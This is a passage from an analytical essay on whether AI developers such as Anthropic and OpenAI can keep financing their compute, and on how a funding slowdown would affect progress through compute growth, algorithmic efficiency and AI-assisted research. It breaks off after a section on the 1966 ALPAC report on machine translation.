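2. Add other costs to the compute commitments. At $5 billion a quarter, close to the third-quarter level without the main non-cash items, these come to $85 billion by the end of 2030, for a total of about $530 billion.
3. Subtract the cash from the costs, which leaves about $295 billion for customers to pay, or $70 billion a year.

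Anthropic's October run rate was already above that level. On these assumptions, it could meet its commitments until the end of 2030 without increasing sales or selling more shares. But half of the commitments would remain after that, and the estimate includes no compute beyond what the company has already ordered. Understanding AI is right that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off. The listing gives Anthropic several years to reach that revenue.

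### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its finances are known mainly from leaks. The first three rows below are sums of yearly forecasts from The Information, as reproduced by The Decoder. The last two rows come from the *Financial Times*, as relayed by the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The Information and the *Financial Times* may define cash flow slightly differently.

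| Date of forecast | OpenAI's expected cash flow, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +$14 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −$69 billion |
| Early 2026 | −$179 billion |
| May 2026 | −$305 billion |
| September 2026 | −$278 billion |

All three of the earlier forecasts have OpenAI generating about $40 billion in 2030, but the cash it expected to use from 2026 until it broke even rose from $39 billion to $107 billion and then to $218 billion. The amount rose because OpenAI had decided to buy far more compute. Weak sales don't explain the rise, since OpenAI raised its revenue forecast by about 27% at the same time as the latest of these increases.

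CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) gives the main figures in the September plan, which the *Financial Times* took from a company presentation. OpenAI expects revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, with a total of $840 billion over the five years. It expects to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure and, according to Tom's Hardware, $262 billion on everything else, which would leave it $278 billion short. If revenue were 10% lower than forecast, OpenAI would have to raise another $84 billion unless it cut its costs.

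Documents shared with OpenAI's backers put its revenue run rate at close to $50 billion at the end of September, whereas earlier press reports had put it at $70 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). In October, news reports described this gap as a $20 billion reduction in OpenAI's revenue. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın gelir beklentisinde 20 milyar dolarlık düşüş* presents it as a cut to the company's forecast, but the original *Financial Times* story was about the difference between the two run-rate figures.

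An unnamed person told CNBC that the larger figure, $68 billion in CNBC's version, counted gross revenue from sales through partners to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic. An unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI expected its ordinary run rate to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. None of these reports shows that OpenAI lowered its forecast for 2026.

OpenAI's sales appear to be roughly on plan. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, about 50% more than in the second, so second-quarter sales were about $6.7 billion. In March it was taking in $2 billion a month, so the first quarter probably brought in about $6 billion. To reach $36 billion for the year, it would need about $13 billion in the fourth quarter. An annual run rate of $50 billion would bring in $12.5 billion that quarter, even without growth.

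OpenAI's losses still exceed its sales. In *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* cites company documents showing an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, notes that the operating loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares.

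### OpenAI's search for investors

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but in September Altman postponed it, citing concerns about AI safety. Some experts told reporters that the company might also be worried about what public investors would pay for a business with such large losses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, doubted in April that OpenAI would be ready for a public company's reporting duties in 2026. She had also expressed concern within the company that it might not be able to pay for its computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. She and Altman denied that they disagreed.

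Without a listing, OpenAI turned to private investors again. It had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and this time it sought at least $30 billion. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times based on unnamed sources. One source expected the total to reach as much as $20 billion. CNBC's sources later put the round at $15 billion.

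Bloomberg's sources say OpenAI had wanted a valuation of $1.4 trillion, while investors who spoke to Reuters said $1.5 trillion (CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*). All of these people spoke anonymously, but their accounts agree that OpenAI raised less money than it wanted, and at a lower valuation.

The disappointing round doesn't put OpenAI in immediate danger. Investors still paid 47% more than in March, and on the company's own projections the March money will last until 2028. But under the early-2026 forecast, OpenAI would use $57 billion of cash in 2027, so the whole $20 billion round would cover only about four months of that year.

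Some of the March money was also conditional. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. Postponing the listing therefore also postpones that $35 billion, unless OpenAI can show that it has built AGI.

### Whether investors forced a turn to profit

*Finance and AI Timelines* forecast a forced turn to profit within 12 to 18 months, a deadline that fell between about April and October 2026. OpenAI did some of what the paper described. It put advertisements in ChatGPT, a step Altman had once called a last resort, and stopped supporting its video generator, Sora. Ekonomist's *OpenAI’dan 800 milyar dolarlık revizyon*, relaying CNBC's unnamed sources, reports that in February OpenAI told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. It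 had earlier talked of $1.4 trillion, and people had begun to worry that its plans were too large for its likely revenue.

These changes look like a response to investors, but they weren't a shift toward profit. OpenAI raised its record sum a month after the smaller target became known. By September it expected to spend $856 billion on compute by 2030, and its operating losses were still growing. There also hasn't been a bear market, usually defined as a fall of at least 20%. When Anthropic listed its shares, the Nasdaq was down just over 11% from early October. The forecast's dates were wrong, but nobody has yet seen how developers would behave in a bear market.

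The author also misjudged which products would make money. The essay describes selling to businesses as difficult and says that the agents businesses want need very different skills from AI research. Yet Anthropic's growth came largely from Claude Code, its programming agent. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 to 11,900. Programming is a large part of AI research, so a company under pressure to earn money could keep working on some of the abilities that AI research needs.

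The claim that investors price these firms as product companies has held up better. Counting sales through partners, OpenAI and Anthropic each had annualized revenue of about $70 billion at the end of September. In November investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had been worth less than a quarter as much as OpenAI in early 2025, and its valuation overtook OpenAI's as its sales caught up. This is what one would expect if investors mainly look at revenue, although fast-growing sales could also have persuaded them that Anthropic was more likely to reach AGI.

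But investors who care about revenue may still want research to continue. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic before the listing, expects most of the value in AI to go to whoever is at the frontier. An investor who believes this will see research as a cost of keeping customers. The argument that investors will revolt against research spending therefore holds only if customers stop caring whether they have the best model.

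### Lending against a developer's promises

A developer doesn't need to raise the full price of its equipment if someone else will buy it and rent it out. Anthropic gets chips this way, according to Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of the debt behind its chips and data centers. A company that exists only to lease the chips to Anthropic buys them with $34.5 billion in loans, which Anthropic's rent repays. The company borrows the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so it never owes much more than its chips can secure. Broadcom guarantees the $30 billion of senior debt, which is repaid first, but not the $4.5 billion of junior debt.

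If Anthropic stopped paying while the whole sum was outstanding and the chips sold for $10 billion, the senior lenders would receive the $10 billion, Broadcom would owe them the remaining $20 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing. If the chips sold for $32 billion, the senior lenders would recover everything without any payment from Broadcom, and the junior lenders would get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. Broadcom could take over the lease instead of selling the chips. Its liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

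The data centers have similar financing. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this guarantee, lenders charge 7.75% interest at one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York. Epoch thinks the rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's guarantee.

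The junior loan is the best evidence for Epoch's view that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, because its lenders had to rely on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. But it made up only 13% of the chip financing, and the rest is mainly evidence that lenders trust Broadcom.

Broadcom may be unable to guarantee the much larger deals it plans with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The three companies plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers through 2028, and the Anthropic deal covers just over one. At the same price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in the Anthropic deal, it could owe up to $580 billion, less whatever developers had already repaid. Epoch expects a record of successful payments to reassure lenders and make later deals cheaper. For deals of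 this size, lenders would probably have to accept more debt without a guarantee.

### When suppliers pay their customers

Critics call some of this financing circular, because suppliers provide money that comes back to them as sales. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion even though no outside customer has paid anything. Growth in those sales would be poor evidence of demand for AI.

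OpenAI's March round fits this description fairly well. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell OpenAI cloud services and chips, provided $80 billion of the $122 billion, and SoftBank provided another $30 billion. Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon and Google, which have invested in it, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the planned buyers in the private placement.

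But outside customers now pay Anthropic a great deal. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, compared with $9.9 billion for its entire compute bill. About three-quarters of the money it raised in November came from the public offering. The objection is stronger against OpenAI, whose operating costs are about twice its revenue.

A supplier also has good reasons to invest in a customer that is short of capital but whose products are in real demand. Whether this is reckless depends on how much the customer's own customers spend. If their spending keeps rising, the supplier's money just brings purchases forward, but if it doesn't, the supplier will lose its investment as well as its sales.

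### Competition from cheap open models

Competition can reduce the money developers have left for research after serving customers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let customers avoid paying OpenAI or Anthropic. In a Capgemini study cited by Khaleej Times, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more of these models over the next year as AI costs exceeded their budgets. OpenAI has cut prices to win business from Anthropic and to counter cheaper Chinese open-weight models, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, an account of the *Financial Times* report on the company's forecasts.

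A price war could leave Anthropic with much less money for research. According to its accounts, the company spends about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue, leaving 85 cents for everything else. If it halved its prices while its costs and usage stayed the same, the same work would bring in 50 cents and leave 35. Its gross margin would still be 70%, which is healthy for a software company, but it would have 59% less money for research and other costs. Usage would have to rise to about 2.4 times its current level to make up the difference.

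Usage might well rise that much. OpenAI told investors that its price cuts had increased usage, according to the Paypers. Serving costs are also falling. Anthropic says its September models were much cheaper to use than their predecessors, and that it preserved its margins. So far, Anthropic's margins have risen sharply while open models have improved.

The threat would become more serious if open models got good enough for most work. A developer can charge a lot for a better model when the difference matters to the customer, but few companies need the best model for routine tasks such as sorting invoices. Developers could then fail to raise enough money even if AI kept improving, because customers would no longer pay enough for the improvements. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has already been looking to replace some of its use of Claude with its own models.

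### How one company's trouble could spread

AI's possible funders aren't independent of one another. Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-center business all base much of their expected growth on contracts with OpenAI, according to Reporter.gr. If OpenAI couldn't pay, these companies would have less money to invest in its competitors. This weakens a reply to *Finance and AI Timelines* that AI has many possible funders, so research would survive if some of them withdrew. If ten funders each had an independent 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance that all ten would withdraw that year would be one in ten billion, but this calculation doesn't apply to funders that depend on the same customer.

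The October reports about OpenAI's run rate were a small example of this. TRT Haber reports that the Nasdaq fell 1.4% and shares in Nvidia, Oracle and the memory maker Micron also fell. OpenAI had not reported a fall in sales, and much of the apparent $20 billion gap seems to have come from a different way of counting.

A shortage of credit can also hurt developers through their suppliers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that if this became scarce or expensive, capacity it had ordered might arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all. Anthropic could therefore run short of compute even if it had plenty of cash and loyal customers.

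But one developer's financial weakness doesn't have to stop others from raising money. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's disappointing funding round, investors gave Anthropic more than it had first asked for. They seem to have judged the two companies separately, which makes a general withdrawal of funding less likely, at least while one of them has strong accounts.

### What would count as a failure to raise money

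According to the capital claim, a leading developer will eventually make a well-prepared offer to investors and find too few buyers. A well-prepared offer should include audited accounts and a price the company is willing to lower. The offer would fail if the company withdrew it for lack of demand or raised less than half of what it sought. Anthropic's listing, the largest such test so far, clearly succeeded.

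OpenAI's autumn round is harder to classify. It will have raised two-thirds of the minimum OpenAI wanted if it ends at $20 billion, and just over a third if it stays at $11 billion. But OpenAI was seeking a much higher valuation than it had in March, so investors may have been rejecting the price rather than the company. OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027, and a failed listing at a lower valuation would be much stronger evidence for the capital claim.

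The other sign to look for is a developer cancelling compute contracts because it can't pay. OpenAI lowered its spending target in February, but there are no reports that it cancelled any contracts. Most of Anthropic's contracts are very hard to cancel. The main exception is its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after initial periods that run out in January and March 2027. At full delivery the deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter, so ending it would be the company's quickest way to save a lot of money.

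Anthropic might also end the deal because it had found cheaper chips elsewhere, but it would then probably replace the capacity. If it replaced little of it and still had more customers than it could serve, a shortage of money would be the most likely reason.

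## What happens to progress if spending stops growing

If spending on AI stopped rising, computing power would grow more slowly and progress would probably slow too. The size of the slowdown would depend on whether developers could find better methods without buying more computing power.

### Buying chips on a flat budget

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has been tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. If this year's stock is 100 units, it was 33 a year ago, so the industry bought 67 units this year. If the industry keeps spending the same amount and chips keep improving by 30% a year, it will buy 87 units next year, 113 the year after, and 146 the year after that. The stock will grow to 187, then 300, then 446.

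The stock grows by a factor of about 1.9, 1.6 and 1.5 in those three years. Growth keeps slowing towards a factor of 1.3 a year, the rate at which the chips improve. The table compares this with what happens if spending falls and stays at the lower level, assuming nobody retires old chips.

| Annual spending | Growth, year 1 | Growth, year 2 | Growth, year 3 | Stock after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
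| Rises enough to keep the stock tripling | 3× | 3× | 3× | 27× |
| Stays flat | 1.87× | 1.60× | 1.49× | 4.5× |
| Falls by a quarter | 1.65× | 1.51× | 1.44× | 3.6× |
| Falls by half | 1.43× | 1.39× | 1.37× | 2.7× |
| Falls by 90% | 1.09× | 1.10× | 1.12× | 1.3× |

The world's computing power would still grow if spending were cut by 90%. But after three years of flat spending, the total would be only a sixth of what continued yearly tripling would have produced. If chips lasted only three years, growth on a flat budget would slow to 1.3 times a year by the third year.

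A developer that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, gets less from a flat budget because it loses last year's chips unless it keeps paying for them. Its computing power grows only as fast as rents fall, or by a factor of about 1.3 a year if rents follow the cost of chips. But rents rose about 30% in early 2026 because compute was scarce. They could also fall steeply in a crash if other customers stopped renting, and a developer that still had cash would then get more compute for the same money.

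### A model of time horizons and compute

The 2025 model by Whitfill and colleagues converts slower growth in compute into slower growth in time horizons. The argument has four steps:

1. A system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and compute is the only input that limits this work. Ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out.
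3. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles within months into growth at a proportional rate.
4. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. The model can produce this only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always brings the same percentage increase in the time horizon.

The result is

**growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)**

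These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a rate of 4× a year gives 2× a year. The number s measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and the paper estimates it at about 0.45. Ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, thus gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The number r measures how strongly algorithms respond to experimental compute, and an estimate for OpenAI is about 0.95. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

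To check the fourth step, the researchers compared models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, somewhat less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores. A single value of s explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, or 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The largest models did slightly worse than a straight-line fit predicts. If that pattern is real, a slowdown in compute would slow progress more than the main model predicts.

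The projection uses OpenAI's 2025 plans, in which its compute grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, the date given by the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 would slip by four.

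These dates are already outdated, because OpenAI has since decided to buy far more compute and time horizons have grown faster than the paper's trend. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from about a week now, they would reach a month in 2027, two years earlier than the paper projected. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, so faster growth in compute doesn't obviously explain the acceleration. Developers may have been getting a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, or AI may have started to speed up the research.

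The result depends on the second step, which treats compute as the only input to better algorithms. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The comparison of Llama and Qwen doesn't test the assumption because it holds the training methods fixed.

The next table shows how much the results depend on this assumption. The middle column uses the paper's formula, with both kinds of compute growing at the same rate. The last column keeps s at 0.45 but is based on the assumption that algorithms would still improve threefold a year regardless of compute growth.

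| Growth in compute per year | Growth in time horizon if algorithms depend on compute | Growth in time horizon if algorithms improve 3× a year regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.6× | 2.7× |
| 1.5× | 1.4× | 2.0× |
| 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.9× |
| None | None | 1.6× |

The two versions fit a period of rapid growth in compute about equally well, so it is hard to tell from past data which is right. But on a flat rental budget, time horizons would take three years to double in the first version and a little over one year in the second.

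Accounting for human researchers in the model makes little difference. According to the paper's appendix, halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of time horizons by 45%, instead of 50%, mainly because OpenAI's staff has been growing by a factor of only 1.6 a year. A large supply of AI systems that do research might make much more difference.

### How fast methods improve

Better methods could soften the effect of a funding freeze if they kept arriving quickly without more compute, but researchers disagree about how fast methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the usual estimate, that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5× a year from time horizons, and a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and others estimates 6× a year from benchmark scores.

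The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several benchmark scores, the post tracks the least training compute with which any model had reached that score, and measures how quickly that minimum fell. The median decline was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×.

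Ho reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gives a best guess of 10×, but indicates that this estimate could easily change.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | First stage of training |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× | Mostly first stage, measured by time horizons |
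| Ho and others (2025) | 6× | 2–50× | Mostly first stage, measured by benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16–60× | – | Matching the scores of earlier models |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 2–50× | All training |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. The MIRI estimate is especially noisy, with results for individual scores running from 2× to about 30,000× a year. A critic in the comments on the full post objected that two models had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. The author removed them and got 44× and 16×. The critic then withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable. The critic nevertheless predicted a fall of about 13× over the following year.

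Much of the disagreement comes from measuring two different things. MIRI's post measures catch-up, or how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls. A follower knows that the result is possible and can train on the leader's output. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If catch-up runs at 16× a year, a model that needed $1 billion of training compute can be matched a year later for about $60 million. A crash would therefore do little to stop existing abilities from spreading to cheaper models. But fast catch-up is weak evidence that the leading developer could keep advancing on a fixed budget, because the leader has nobody to copy.

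Some improvements also need scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Those components accounted for a gain of less than 10×, and innovations from other research added a further factor of less than 10. Most of the 22,000-fold gain remained unexplained at small scale.

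The missing gains seem to appear in larger models. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Transformers needed about an eighth as much compute as LSTMs to reach a modest standard of prediction, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a stricter one. Extending this trend to the compute levels of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360×. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

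If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from developers spending more on compute, which increased the gains from a few old ideas. On a flat budget, those gains would shrink. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and, as Epoch AI points out, the results are extrapolated across a range of compute spanning a factor of about 100,000.

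An appendix to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, shows how much scale could matter. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. In the usual model, capability is A × T. In an extreme alternative it is

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

In the alternative model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. When A and T are both 100, each model gives a capability of 10,000. If researchers then raise A to 1,000 without adding compute, capability rises to 100,000 in the usual model but stays at 10,000 in the alternative.

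According to the same appendix, however, developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work better at the existing scale, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

Better data could also help. Ho observes that capabilities improved during the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks data quality explains this better than scale does. This is evidence against tying progress too closely to the size of training runs, but weaker evidence against the model from Whitfill and colleagues, which counts all research compute, including experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on better data, so a developer short of money might have to cut that too.

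### Whether AI systems could do the research instead

AI systems might reduce the need for new money by doing the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff or compute. Better algorithms make a more capable system, which helps find better algorithms. Progress speeds up only if each trip around this loop more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find:

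**return to research × extra research effort per point × points from better algorithms > 1**

The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper fills in the terms as follows:

- **Return to research: about 1.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so 1% more research effort has bought about 1% more efficiency.
- **Points from better algorithms: about 6.5.** This is how far the index rises when effective compute grows 2.7 times.
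- **Extra research effort per point: unknown.** It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

The paper then makes a rough estimate of the unknown term. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. The paper calls the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

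Below the threshold, AI research assistants still help, but they can't fully replace growing inputs. In the simplest version of the model, with staff and compute fixed, each further point at 9% takes about 7% longer than the one before, so progress would be half as fast after ten points. Cheaper chips would make this gradual slowdown even milder.

The conclusion depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs grow threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold since coding agents arrived, and some of the tenfold improvement may come from larger training runs. Both would raise the threshold. Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a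 note on it and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The developers' own measurements show AI taking on more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures measure how much OpenAI puts into agents, which can grow faster than the benefit it gets from them.

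Some measures of output have improved too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged code representing very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in research with those of its researchers. Its 2025 models did better than the researcher half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is closer to measuring real research than a count of code is, but it doesn't measure finished discoveries.

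A test by METR also suggests that AI agents run out of useful ideas quickly. METR asked six models to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster to train. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. Agents found some improvements for less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. Better models can find harder improvements, so later systems may not plateau at the same point.

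AI may also speed up only part of the job. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one. Even if they cut that process's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. After that, progress would depend on the other process.

AI agents that do research also cost money, about $150,000 a year for each human researcher at $600 a working day, and they run on the same scarce chips as everything else. They can replace salaries more easily than the compute that experiments need. About 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and training in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. An agent that proposes twice as many experiments still needs the compute to run them. It could save compute by choosing better experiments, so its research judgment matters a lot.

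The agents might also improve in ways that don't bring in money. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing code, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy would pay for. A developer could make rapid progress on narrow capabilities without earning much more from customers, so its funding problem would remain.

### Who would keep going after a crash

A crash would hurt developers that depend on outside money much more than companies that can pay for research from other profits. Google is the clearest example of the second kind. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta owned about another 10%. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Google DeepMind had access to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, only slightly fewer than OpenAI.

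Companies like these could keep buying chips even without borrowing. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could have paid for 72% of their capex from operating cash flow, without borrowing, selling new shares or drawing on savings. That is close to the table's example of spending that falls by a quarter, in which the chip stock still grows 3.6 times in three years. This assumes that the companies pay no dividends and that their cash flow survives the crash, though some of it comes from renting compute to AI developers.

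If an AI company failed, the surviving companies would have less reason to keep spending. Google, for example, might value a better model mainly as a defence against OpenAI, and could slow its spending if OpenAI ran out of money. But survivors could buy a failed competitor's equipment cheaply and hire its researchers, so total research might fall proportionally less than the number of companies.

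A government could keep a frontier project going without replacing the whole industry's investment. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which a large country's government could afford if it thought the technology vital. But even with the money, it might not be able to get enough chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, China, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The government would also have to decide before research teams broke up.

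Developers with less money could protect research by moving compute away from other uses. OpenAI dropped Sora partly to free up compute, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Anthropic has less room to do this. About two-thirds of its compute in the first half of 2026 already went to training, research and internal use, so giving up all its users would bring a one-time increase in research compute of only about half. It would also lose the revenue that pays for the chips. A company short of cash is more likely to move compute from research to paying users. If Anthropic cut the share for research from two-thirds to one-third, research compute would fall by half even if its total compute stayed the same.

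More efficient serving could ease this conflict. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times, but newer chips are better suited to running agents. If customers' use grew more slowly than this capacity, a developer could serve them with a smaller share of its chips. So far demand has usually absorbed the extra capacity, though it might not in a crash.

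### A test of how much progress depends on compute

If progress depends on compute as closely as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a developer whose compute growth halves should see its capability growth halve too. Epoch's index suits this test better than METR's time horizons, which are less reliable for the strongest systems. Take a developer that quadruples its research compute every year and gains about 16 points a year on the index. Suppose its compute growth falls to 2× a year:

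- If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, the yearly gain should fall to about 8 points.
- If algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless, it should fall only to about 12.
- If AI systems are taking over enough of the research, it might hardly fall at all.

The slowdown would have to last at least two years, because developers need time to turn new chips into new models, and algorithmic progress can continue for some months on the results of earlier experiments. The researchers would also have to count research compute separately from the compute that serves customers, because a developer might cut one to protect the other. Anthropic's published accounts now make a rough separation possible.

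Comparing developers today won't settle the matter. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, so under strict proportionality OpenAI's yearly gain should be about four-fifths of Anthropic's, or 13 points against 16. That difference is too small to distinguish from the effects of luck and release dates. The companies also learn from each other's products and hire each other's staff, which helps the slower one keep up. A slowdown affecting all the leading developers at once would be much more informative, because none of them could benefit from the progress of a competitor whose compute was still growing quickly.

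## What earlier funding collapses did to research

No leading AI developer has yet run out of money, so estimates of the effects come mostly from models. But AI researchers have lost their funding before, in periods called AI winters. By the usual account there were two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. They support the capital claim only if funders withdrew while the technology was still improving at a useful rate. If it had already stalled, technical failure caused the loss of money.

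### The ALPAC report of 1966

The first big funding cut was to machine translation. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small, restricted set of Russian sentences into English. US agencies then spent about a decade paying researchers to do the same for ordinary scientific writing. In 1964 the agencies appointed a committee, ALPAC, to assess the results. It concluded in 1966 that no machine could translate general scientific text without human help, and that none was likely to do so soon.

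*ALPAC* (John Hutchins, 1996) sets out the committee's evidence. After eight years of work, the Georgetown researchers still needed people to correct the machine output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than human ones. At the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, translating a document by machine took 109 days, mostly because of correction and production, while outside translators took at least 65 days. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month.

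ALPAC put government spending at $20 million over ten years, though Hutchins thinks only $12–13 million went to American research on machine translation. After ALPAC's report, substantial US funding disappeared for about twenty years. But several projects had ended before the report, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. Other projects continued, including one at the University of Texas that stopped in 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from Siemens. Researchers in Europe and Japan also kept making progress, and in *Machine Translation*, Hutchins describes a revival in the 1980s based on new approaches.

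The technical disappointment clearly came before the cut, but the committee may have prolonged the delay unnecessarily. It asked only whether machines could help the US government read Russian, and ignored commercial uses and other languages. It also emphasized the negative results. Of 22 translators who tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six found it about the same, yet the main report quoted one translator's complaints at length.

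### The Lighthill report and the 1970s

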